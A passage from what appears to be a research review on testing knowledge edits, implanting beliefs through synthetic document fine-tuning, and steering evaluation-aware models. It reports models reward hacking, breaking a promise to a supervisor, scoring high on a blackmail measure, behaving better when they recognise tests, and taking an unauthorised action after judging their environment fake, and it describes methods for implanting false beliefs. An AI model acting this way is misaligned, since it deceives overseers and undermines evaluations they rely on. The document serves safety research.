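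This result is expected from how these methods work, because the subject's key is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. Gradient descent on the negated sentence makes "English" more probable, and nothing in the procedure requires the increase to depend on "not". The result is direct evidence that edits made from negated sentences mostly link a name to a word. For ordinary edits the evidence is indirect, because an edit that changed the fact would also make "English" more probable after "is".

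### Asking whether the new fact is true

In a second test, without negation, Liu, Xu and colleagues turned each edit into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and told the model to reply only "True" or "False". With MEMIT on Multi-CounterFact, Qwen gave the target on 93.4% of the original queries but scored only 37.3% on the statements. Llama scored 98.2% and 64.6%. On MQuAKE, Qwen dropped from 69.9% to 14.9% and Llama from 96.7% to 32.8%.

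The scoring makes these drops look larger than they are. Liu, Xu and colleagues left out statements that the model judged true both before and after editing, but kept those it judged true before and false after. A statement judged true before editing could therefore lower the score but never raise it. Suppose a model judges 20 of 100 statements true before editing. Afterwards it judges 15 of those 20 true, and 40 of the other 80. It now judges 55% of all the statements true, but its score is 40 out of 85, or 47%, because the 15 are left out.

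The test can also overstate success, because the right reply is always "True" and a model that replied "True" to everything would score 100%. When the researchers used a method called EMMET on Qwen with MQuAKE edits, the model gave the target on only 38.2% of queries but scored 74.1% on the statements, while every other method scored below 17%. A general shift towards "True" could explain EMMET's high score. Adding an equal number of false statements, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is Italian", would show whether it does.

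Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, varied the answer format in another way and also tested the unedited model. After making 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they asked it either to write the answer or to choose it from options that included the answer it gave before editing.

| Model | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% |
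| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit and RLEdit look similar when the model writes its answer. When the model has to choose an answer instead, AlphaEdit's edits still work, but RLEdit's have little effect compared with the unedited model. This result doesn't support Liu, Xu and colleagues' broader suggestion that editing a small, precise part of a model is bound to conflict with changing what it knows, because AlphaEdit is one of the methods they criticise.

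### When the old answer comes back

An edited model can also return to the old answer when the new one is right. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" correctly, but goes back to Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" is placed before it.

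The text added before the query was a similar question, the old answer repeated, or a Wikipedia summary of the old answer. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct then gave the old answer. Without the added text, all four editing methods had an efficacy of 100%.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
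| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

When building the test set, Xie and colleagues kept only cases that fitted their definition of superficial editing. These figures therefore come from cases selected for vulnerability and don't estimate how often edits fail in general.

All three kinds of text also contain the old answer, so the model could be copying it from the prompt. To check, a tester could repeat a third person's name instead, such as Angela Merkel. If the model then named Merkel as often as it had given the old answer, repetition would explain the failure, rather than the survival of the old fact. Xie and colleagues found that certain attention heads in later layers moved information about the old answer to the end of the prompt and helped cause the reversal. This fits Holmov and colleagues' finding that a single mask could bring back many original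 answers. But heads that copy words from the prompt could produce some of the same effect.

When Gu and colleagues put a passage supporting one answer before their multiple-choice questions, both the edited and unedited models mostly chose that answer. A passage supporting the old answer cut the AlphaEdit model's choice of the new one from 79.4% to 5.9%, and a passage supporting the new answer raised the unedited model's choice of it from 33.7% to 88.5%. The AlphaEdit model's drop is therefore weak evidence about the edit. Irrelevant passages are a fairer test of stability, and with those the AlphaEdit model still chose the new answer 69.4% of the time.

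### Overfitting to the new answer

Questions to which the new answer cannot be right provide the clearest evidence that edited models give it where it doesn't belong. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called EVOKE to test for this. One of its edits makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. The table shows the average probability that GPT-J gave to the new answer on three kinds of question, with an example of each based on the Microsoft edit.

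| Question | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" | 0.3% | 42.5% | 41.0% | 25.8% |
| "When was Microsoft founded?" | 0.6% | 37.5% | 54.2% | 33.5% |
| "Who is the founder of Amazon?" | 0.3% | 56.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

This is a better design than the negation test. The questions ask for a university or a date, so "Steve Jobs" is clearly wrong, and the unedited model almost never gives that answer. ROME and MEMIT linked the new answer mainly to the subject, Microsoft. Fine-tuning linked it to the relation as well, so the model also became likely to name Jobs as the founder of Amazon. Standard specificity tests use questions like the one about Amazon, so they would miss most of the damage from ROME and MEMIT.

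ROME also raised the probability of the correct answer to the two-step questions from 5.2% to 18.0%. The edit therefore helped the model use the new fact but also led it to overuse the new answer, as Ye and colleagues found too.

Zhang and colleagues then added examples to MEMIT's edits. Adding paraphrases increased overfitting on all of EVOKE's overfitting tests, while adding other facts about the subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, reduced it. This makes sense because paraphrases only add prompts to which the new answer is right.

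Their own remedy, which produces the variant MEMIT-LTI, lowered the new answer's probability on questions about the subject from 33.5% to 20.0%. In the negation test on Llama with Multi-CounterFact, MEMIT-LTI gave the target on 66.9% of negated queries, only slightly fewer than MEMIT's 69.4%. The models and measures differ, but we would expect this contrast if many of the negation failures came from the model's own difficulty with "not".

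### Edits that similar wording triggers

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and keep the edits in an added component called an adapter. For each edit, the adapter stores the edit prompt's hidden state and the new answer. When a new prompt arrives, the adapter finds the stored hidden state nearest to the new prompt's and applies that edit if the two are close enough. This works only if prompts with the same meaning as the edit prompt have hidden states closer to that prompt's than prompts that only have similar wording.

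In a model's internal representations, a prompt about a different subject can be closer to an edit than a paraphrase of the edit is. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2025) call this lexical bias in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*. For an edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", the prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" can be closer than "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", although only the latter is about Pittsburgh. They compared paraphrases with irrelevant but similarly worded prompts from the CounterFact dataset. In the second layer, the irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit in 46% of cases for T5-small, 10% for GPT-2 XL and 11% for Llama-2-7B. However, both kinds of prompt shared about the same proportion of words with the edit on average, so word order or sentence structure may matter more than the number of shared words.

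With such overlap, no distance threshold works well for every prompt. A strict threshold misses paraphrases, and a loose one applies edits to the wrong questions. An adapter called MELO failed in both ways on GPT-2 XL. On CounterFact it left 100% of irrelevant prompts alone but handled only 2% of paraphrases. On ZsRE it handled 100% of paraphrases but left only 0.4% of irrelevant prompts alone. Averaging the two scores would give about 50% on both datasets and hide the difference.

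Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues trained a small network to move paraphrases closer together and irrelevant prompts further apart. On Llama-2-7B with ZsRE, the adapter handled 97% of paraphrases and left 99% of irrelevant prompts unaffected. When they trained the network only on CounterFact and then used it on ZsRE, those figures fell to 79% and 72%, so part of what the network learned about wording was specific to its training data.

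### Writing the questions

A good question of this kind keeps as much of the edit's wording as possible while making the edited answer wrong. These examples use the edits to Darrieux's mother tongue and the Eiffel Tower, and a new edit that changes Aristotle's teacher from Plato to Socrates.

| What changes | Question | Right answer after the edit | Likely answer if the edit made only a link |
|---|---|---|---|
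| Negation | "Of French and English, the one that is not Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" | French | English |
| Roles | "Whom did Aristotle teach?" | Alexander the Great | Socrates |
| Meaning of the same words | "In which city is the half-size Eiffel Tower at the Paris Las Vegas hotel?" | Las Vegas | Rome |
| Form of the answer | "True or false: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" | False | True |

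Naming two options gives the negated sentence a single right answer. The unedited model should answer "English", so an edit that didn't affect this question would produce the same wrong answer as a crude link. The control is again a set of negated questions about facts from ordinary training. In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim (2025) focus on cases where a model knows the answer to the positive question but misses the negation, so missing knowledge isn't mistaken for a failure to understand "not".

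Scoring can help too. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested unedited models on pairs of prompts that differ only by a negation. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on 95.2% of the positive prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They also checked whether adding the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction at all. If $\ell_P(a)$ is the score that the model gives to answer $a$ after prompt $P$, the test is whether

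$$\ell_{\text{neg}}(y_-) - \ell_{\text{neg}}(y_+) \;>\; \ell_{\text{pos}}(y_-) - \ell_{\text{pos}}(y_+)$$

where $y_+$ is the right answer to the positive prompt and $y_-$ the right answer to the negated one. Llama passed on 97.4% of pairs. It nearly always responded to "not", but often too weakly to change its answer. A tester could run this check on both edited facts and ordinary ones. If "not" shifted the model's preference much less often for edited facts, that would be better evidence of a shortcut than a high error rate.

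Questions that reverse the roles need a relation that works in only one direction, unlike "sibling" or "twin city", for which the edited answer may be right both ways. A tester could also ask "Whom did Socrates teach?", to which Aristotle is now a right answer. But language models often cannot reverse a fact that they learned in one direction. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem, known as the reversal curse, in edited models. A failure on that question is weak evidence against the edit unless the unedited model can reverse similar facts.

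For questions that reuse the same words with another meaning, the unedited model must already give the right answer. If it didn't know about the tower in Las Vegas before the edit, its answer of "Rome" afterwards could simply be a guess based on the edited fact. True-or-false questions need equal numbers of true and false statements, and multiple-choice questions need the right option in each position equally often. Testers should always record how often the model gives the edited answer as well as how often it is wrong, because a wrong date for Microsoft's founding, such as 1985, doesn't show the link that the answer "Steve Jobs" would.

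## Measuring how far a belief added by fine-tuning spreads

Edited models often give the new answer to questions where it is wrong, partly because researchers fit each edit to a few short sentences. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), researchers instead generate thousands of documents in which a claim is true, then train the model on them as if they were ordinary text. Safety researchers use SDF to give a model a chosen belief, to improve its behaviour or to find out what it would do if it held that belief.

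### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B and one at a time. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world where the claim is true, with supporting background and likely consequences.
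2. Ask a language model for types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and then for specific ideas within each type.
3. Have the language model write about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each, then critique and revise them.
4. Put a fixed tag in front of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Both make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
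5. Fine-tune the model to predict the next token in this text.

The universe context specifies details that a one-line edit omits, such as whether somebody moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome or it has always stood there.

Fine-tuning on varied documents might change a concept because no single shortcut helps predict them all. If the documents place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a link from "Eiffel Tower" to "Rome" would help a model predict an encyclopedia entry, but not a Roman hotel's description of its view or a Paris guidebook that leaves the tower out. Changing the model's belief about where the tower is would help with all three. Training could still produce many separate shortcuts instead.

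Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the universe context. More variety made little difference to scores on direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved scores on questions where the claim mattered indirectly. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that adding paraphrases to a weight edit increased overfitting.

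Varied documents also make testing harder, because they state more of the belief's consequences and leave fewer unseen questions to test. If a document says that hotter ovens wear out sooner, a question about a bakery's maintenance costs may test recall rather than inference. Testers should search the documents for answers to their questions and report results separately for questions whose answers don't appear there.

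### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues judge the depth of a belief by three properties. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning. Testing for it is a broader version of the ripple-effect tests for edited facts. Robustness is whether the belief survives scrutiny and argument. The third property is whether the model internally represents the claim the way it represents true statements. The table shows how their tests apply to the cake claim.

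| Property | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Downstream task | Write the code for a smart oven |
| Generality | Causal implication | What temperature-related safety rules does a commercial bakery need? |
| Generality | Rough estimate | How much do bakeries spend on maintaining equipment? |
| Robustness | Adversarial prompt | "You were just finetuned on something false", followed by a question about baking |
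| Robustness | Self-critique | What is false in this text, which recommends 450°F? |
| Robustness | Debate | Another model argues against 450°F for four turns |
| Internal similarity | Truth probe | Does a classifier trained on other true and false statements label the claim as true? |

They compared SDF with a system prompt, which is an instruction that comes before the conversation, and with AlphaEdit. For the system prompt, they used the most effective of 20 written by Claude. For AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single-sentence edits.

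Prompted models and SDF models both used the claims in related tasks, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. When challenged, prompted models often abandoned the claim, but SDF models usually kept it and sometimes argued for it to their opponent. For example, one claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, though they actually rejected it. After the warning about fine-tuning on false claims, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%. The prompted and AlphaEdit models answered that it had failed.

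Longer reasoning made little difference. When an SDF version of Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, it changed its position in 10% of cases or fewer. The fine-tuning documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit, which works best with short subjects and answers. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and identifying it requires a long subject, which makes the edit less precise. The result shows that AlphaEdit is poor at implanting a whole story, but it may do better with one-line facts.

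The truth probe labelled most claims as true, and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims came from SDF or from a prompt. But prompted models often abandoned those claims when challenged, so passing the probe does not show that a belief is stable.

SDF can make a model bring up the claim everywhere, and none of the tests in the table penalises this. In one example, after the researchers implanted a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, the model mentioned Relyvrio in advice about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The tag and the web pages reduced such mentions without eliminating them. A high generality score should therefore be reported together with how often the model raises the claim where it is irrelevant.

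### Plausible and implausible claims

SDF worked less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues divided their claims into four groups:

- **After the knowledge cutoff:** events too recent for the model's original training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- **Before the cutoff:** false but believable events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.
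- **Subtle:** technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- **Egregious:** obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The cake claim is also in this group.

Beliefs in the last group were the most fragile. The model trained on the gravity claim used the wrong law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training predicted success fairly well, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 for most measures.

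A stricter probe showed the same pattern. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones and tested each on a subject left out of its training. The classifiers detected none of the after-cutoff claims and missed three of the five before-cutoff claims, but they detected the others. Including true implanted claims made it harder for a classifier to succeed just by recognising material from synthetic documents. Detection still does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the classifier seems to have relied partly on words of surprise, which are far more common in the synthetic documents than in web text.

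High scores on false claims about events after the model's training cutoff are weak evidence that the fine-tuning worked, because the unedited model already assigned many of these claims a higher probability than the truth. The real events were surprising, so a false version in which they did not happen seemed more likely.

### A belief that did not guide later learning

A belief can affect both how a model answers questions and what it learns from later training. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the second effect in *Shallow Beliefs*.

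Jose and Stastny studied reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score during reinforcement learning, for example by ending a program before its tests can fail. Models that learn to cheat sometimes become harmful in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One remedy is inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. They tested whether implanting that message as a belief before reinforcement learning would also prevent emergent misalignment.

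They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, containing roughly ten times as many tokens as Slocum and colleagues used per claim. The documents describe a future in which AI companies welcome reward hacking because it exposes faults in their tests. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, rewarding it for cheating.

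Before the reinforcement learning, the implanted belief passed all the tests. The model expressed it far more often than the unmodified model did when answering direct questions, doing related tasks, critiquing itself, debating and responding to adversarial prompts. It also judged cheating answers, including its own, more favourably. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Each score below is the average of nine measures of misaligned behaviour, and higher is worse.

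| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| With the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

The table leaves out a tenth measure, a blackmail scenario, because the documents alone raised that score from about 0 to about 0.9. Across all ten measures, separate runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and 0.25 to 0.36 without them. For the model with the documents, reinforcement learning on a version of the problems that prevented cheating raised the nine-measure score only to 0.334, so most of the increase when cheating was possible came from learning to cheat. Inoculation prompts kept misalignment close to the level in models that never learned to cheat.

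SDF did shape later learning in another experiment. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. The unmodified model did not strongly link the two. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, the model gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Neither step had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF at this scale can add a new association but does not easily override one the model learned from far more text in its original training.

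### What the belief tests missed

The belief tests did not predict how the model would learn, but that doesn't prove the belief was false or superficial. A model could genuinely represent cheating as acceptable and still become misaligned, if the misalignment spreads through associations that the explicit belief does not control. The success of inoculation prompting does not settle this either. Researchers remove the prompt after training, so the model may learn to misbehave only when the prompt is present, whereas an implanted belief is always present and cannot serve as that kind of condition.

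Another possible explanation is that the tests measured a slightly different belief from the one relevant to the model's cheating. A sample document praises AI systems that find loopholes "and tell us about them", and a sample multiple-choice question describes a system that reports its loophole to the developers. During reinforcement learning, the model cheated without reporting anything. It could have accepted everything in that document and still treated silent cheating as wrong. The model viewed its own cheating answers more favourably than the unmodified model did, which counts against this explanation, but it may still not have approved of them.

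Other questions covered the invented history, such as whether an engineering association had published a standard for this kind of testing. A model can learn that history without changing how it represents cheating. A question that better distinguishes the two would describe a model that cheats and hides it, then ask whether its developers should be pleased. Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific cheats might have worked better, and they tested only one model and one set of problems. Still, anyone who implants a belief to influence later training needs to test the effect by running some of that training.

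### Moving a belief between checkpoints

The results also depend on when researchers add the belief. Developers first train a base model on a large amount of text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Because repeating post-training is expensive, researchers usually apply SDF to the finished assistant. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, 2026) found that applying SDF at this stage weakens the model's distinction between real and invented things, an effect they call reality drift.

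Their alternative, grafting, fine-tunes the base model on the documents and adds the resulting change in weights to the assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \theta_{\text{base, after documents}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

They first tried it on models given a hidden quirk, such as an unusual concern for animal welfare. The documents mention invented companies, people and AI models, which the trained model should treat as real without starting to believe in other invented things. The table gives averages over four quirks in Qwen3-14B. Decisiveness measures how firmly the model chooses between two items, from 0 (at random) to 100 (always the same way).

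| Model | Belief in the documents' inventions | Belief in real things minus other made-up things | Belief in real things minus known fiction | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25.1% | 87.4 points | 84.8 points | 65.3 |
| SDF on the assistant | 95.1% | 31.4 points | 38.6 points | 33.4 |
| Grafting | 98.1% | 69.7 points | 63.0 points | 44.5 |

Both methods succeeded on the measure in the first column, but after SDF on the assistant, the model also gave other made-up things a 59% chance of being real, compared with 23% after grafting. It gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance, compared with 18% after grafting and 3% before training. Much of the apparent belief could therefore come from a general tendency to treat invented names as real. Putting a tag in front of the documents cut belief in other made-up things from 59% to 28%, but it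 also weakened the quirks.

Grafting also had a drawback, because the model learned the documents' invented facts without fully adopting the behaviour they described. In Llama 3.3 70B, belief in those facts reached 97.8%, but the average score for showing the quirks was only 42.5, compared with 74.6 for SDF on the assistant and 27.2 for the unmodified model. A second stage of training on example conversations reduced the difference between the methods to about two points.

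For five ordinary false facts in Qwen3-14B, grafting scored lower than SDF on the assistant at implanting the belief (82 versus 93), but it avoided 73% of the drift on made-up things. The same weight change also worked at each later stage of post-training in the OLMo 3 models, so researchers can reuse it, but they still need to repeat the belief tests after each transfer.

### Using opposite beliefs to measure a motive

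Some researchers implant beliefs in a model to measure something else, so their results depend on the model having adopted those beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please the grader rather than their users or developers. A model's ordinary behaviour can't show this when the grader rewards the same behaviour that users and developers want.

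They therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite beliefs. In the first copy, the documents say that the grader prefers some feature in code, such as double quotes, while the developers prefer the opposite. In the second copy, the preferences are reversed. If $p_1$ is the share of answers with the feature in the first copy and $p_2$ is the share in the second, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

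A positive gap means that the model uses a feature more when the documents pair it with the grader. Both copies train on documents about the same features and authorities, and only the pairing differs. If merely mentioning double quotes in the documents made a model use them more often, this would happen in both copies and cancel out of the gap.

An earlier design, which implanted only one authority's preference, failed because the belief spread too well. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences prevents this inference.

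The same method works for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader in the documents rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. By the same formula, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

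A large gap is good evidence that the beliefs affected behaviour, but a small gap could mean either that the model does not try to satisfy the grader or that it did not use the belief. Højmark and colleagues found that models often recalled a belief when asked about it directly but not while working on a task. To make the beliefs more prominent, they left out the tag and the ordinary web text that Slocum and colleagues had added, but recall remained low in some tasks.

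The early version's small gap could therefore mean that it had absorbed the documents less well, but several checks count against this. Across four stages of training, the coding-style gaps between the grader and other authorities grew, while those between other pairs, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested the method on three models that they had each trained to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three, although on the other three sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

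### Whether the model is only playing along

A model might recognise the documents as synthetic and answer as if it believed them. When Slocum and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate the documents, it rated those for most claims as highly synthetic. But recognising a document does not seem to stop the model from learning its content. When the researchers added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, belief fell only for the egregious claims. Training the model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about SDF did not weaken the beliefs.

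They also compared SDF with telling an unmodified model to pretend a claim was true. The pretending model did well on direct questions, but much worse when they asked it to scrutinise its answers. When a false answer would cause real harm, it was much less likely than the SDF model to stick to subtle and before-cutoff claims. This is good evidence that SDF does more than make a model pretend in the ordinary way.

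Pretending during training can prevent a belief from forming. When the researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend, and then removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. Ordinary questions revealed this failure, but they would not reveal a model that recognised the purpose of the training and kept pretending without any instruction. Højmark and colleagues found no clear sign of doubt about the implanted beliefs in their models' outputs, but they warn that more capable models might notice the change and hide their real preferences.

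In Jose and Stastny's experiment, a model answered every question as if it held the added belief, but the belief did not guide its later learning. Playing along could also explain this, except that the model became more misaligned than one that had never seen the documents. If it had only been acting out the belief, the two should have become about equally misaligned.

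## Testing safety interventions outside the settings they were built on

Safety researchers often want to remove a disposition that they can't observe directly, such as a willingness to deceive, so they count its visible signs. An intervention that only suppresses those signs during tests produces the same counts as one that removes the disposition. *Shallow Beliefs* describes a related case, in which an implanted belief passed its tests but then failed to guide later learning. Mistaking suppression for removal is also more serious than the same mistake with an edited fact. If the Eiffel Tower edit fails in French, a user gets the wrong city, but a developer who makes this mistake with a disposition may release a model because of tests that no longer measure how it behaves in use.

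### Steering a model that recognises tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Suppressing this recognition with a steering vector might reveal how the model usually behaves, but researchers can check this only if they already know its usual behaviour.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a model with a known difference between its behaviour in tests and in deployment. They trained it to add type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a piece of code handles, only when it recognised a test. Steering then made it write code as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained a sign of a test. The steering vector came from the original model, before the training on type hints, so it could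 not encode the new habit. It could still affect coding style in general, which researchers can check by steering the original model too. A habit that researchers add on purpose may also depend on one clear signal, while a disposition that develops during ordinary training may respond to many.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, rebuilt this kind of vector in six open models, using the same 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt mentions a real user and the other an AI evaluator. On new prompts, the vector distinguished honesty-benchmark questions from real users' messages, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model (guessing scores 0.5). But a judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Across prompts, the correlation between the internal signal and the judge's score stayed below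 0.19, close to what random directions gave.

Steering four of the models towards the evaluator side generally made them mention tests more. Steering the other way did not reliably make them mention tests less, because they rarely mentioned tests to begin with. To show that a vector suppresses awareness, researchers need a model that mentions tests often enough for a drop to be visible.

### Six measures that barely vary together

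Even if stated awareness dropped clearly, the model might still recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared six measures of awareness across 37 open models. The measures included how well a model sorts transcripts into tests and real use, how well a classifier can detect the difference from the model's hidden states, and how much the framing of a harmful request changes the model's answer. In the only significant correlation among the 15 pairs of measures, models that sorted transcripts better changed their answers less when the framing changed (ρ = −0.79).

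Noisy measurements could explain some of the low correlations between models, but the measures also disagreed within a single model. When the researchers reworded questions about whether a prompt came from a test, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A classifier trained on hidden states from the original wording still separated test prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. An intervention could likewise make a model's statements about tests wrong or rare while leaving the internal signal in place. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore treats stated awareness as a lower bound on recognition, and notes that models without a written reasoning step mention tests less than 1% of the time without obviously behaving as if they were unaware.

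Some apparent recognition of tests is a response to format. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which some real requests look like benchmark questions and some tests look like casual messages. On these, the AUROC of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.68 to 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models relied on format while larger ones often reasoned about the context. Removing signs of a test from the prompt while steering the hidden states changed the models' behaviour on an average of 70.58% of 200 prompts. The models had shown high awareness on these prompts, so a comparison with equally large but irrelevant changes to the same prompts would help show whether awareness was responsible.

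### When steering only makes a model guess

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, included a control of this kind, and its result changes how the main experiment looks. They told Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by steering with an awareness vector or with features from a sparse autoencoder. Their measure was

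$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the intervention} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}$$

The accuracies marked "about" or "under" in this table follow from the published recovery figures.

| Intervention | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.6% |
| Awareness vector | Under 5% | Under 18% |
| Feature for Japanese emoticons and cute expressions | 21.8% | About 25% |
| Best result from a relevant feature | 25% | About 26% |
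| Sentence in the prompt about being deployed | 83% | About 51% |

The questions have four options, so random guessing gets 25% right. The instruction to do badly had pushed accuracy below 25%, and steering that only disrupted the model's ability to follow that instruction would produce a recovery of about 22%, which is what the emoticon feature achieved. The best relevant feature did only about one percentage point better, on 1,000 questions and after the researchers had tried many combinations of feature and strength. So there is little evidence that any of the features recovered hidden knowledge. The added sentence clearly did, but it changed the prompt rather than the model.

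### Suppressing awareness in a developer's own model

Developers now use this kind of steering when they assess new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic first estimated how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it, using a tool that turns hidden states into short written descriptions. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were unclear. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company, the rate of awareness was roughly 0.3%.

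Anthropic then suppressed three vectors in an early version of the model during simulated conversations. The vectors came from prompts about recognising a test, monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The model mentioned tests less often and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because it cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Control vectors made from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving, had smaller or non-significant effects.

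These results could mean that recognising tests had been improving the model's behaviour. But prompts about tests and monitoring may call for more caution than their counterparts. If the vectors contain some of that caution, suppressing them would make the model more compliant even if it had never recognised a test. Sentences about trains have nothing to do with caution, so they can't rule this out. A better test would use harmful requests in conversations where the model shows no internal sign of recognising a test. If suppressing the vectors raised compliance there by the same amount, recognising tests would not explain the effect.

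Experiments on other models also give reason not to assume that suppressing a model's test awareness makes its score a better estimate of how it behaves in use. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness changes how open reasoning models respond to harmful requests. When Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B, moving it towards "deployment" made it safer and moving it towards "evaluation" made it less safe, the opposite of what Anthropic's result would suggest. The attack success rate shifted by 7.5 percentage points, and random vectors did not reproduce the effect.

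Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated conversation, set over many months, with a user who had become dependent on the model. The model handled it well, and descriptions of its hidden states referred to a graded exercise although nobody had mentioned grading. In other transcripts, similar descriptions suggested that the model thought its environment was fake and had given it an opening for an unauthorised action. The model then took that action. These examples came from an early version of the model and mostly from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they do not show how common either pattern is.

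### Taking gender out of a profession classifier

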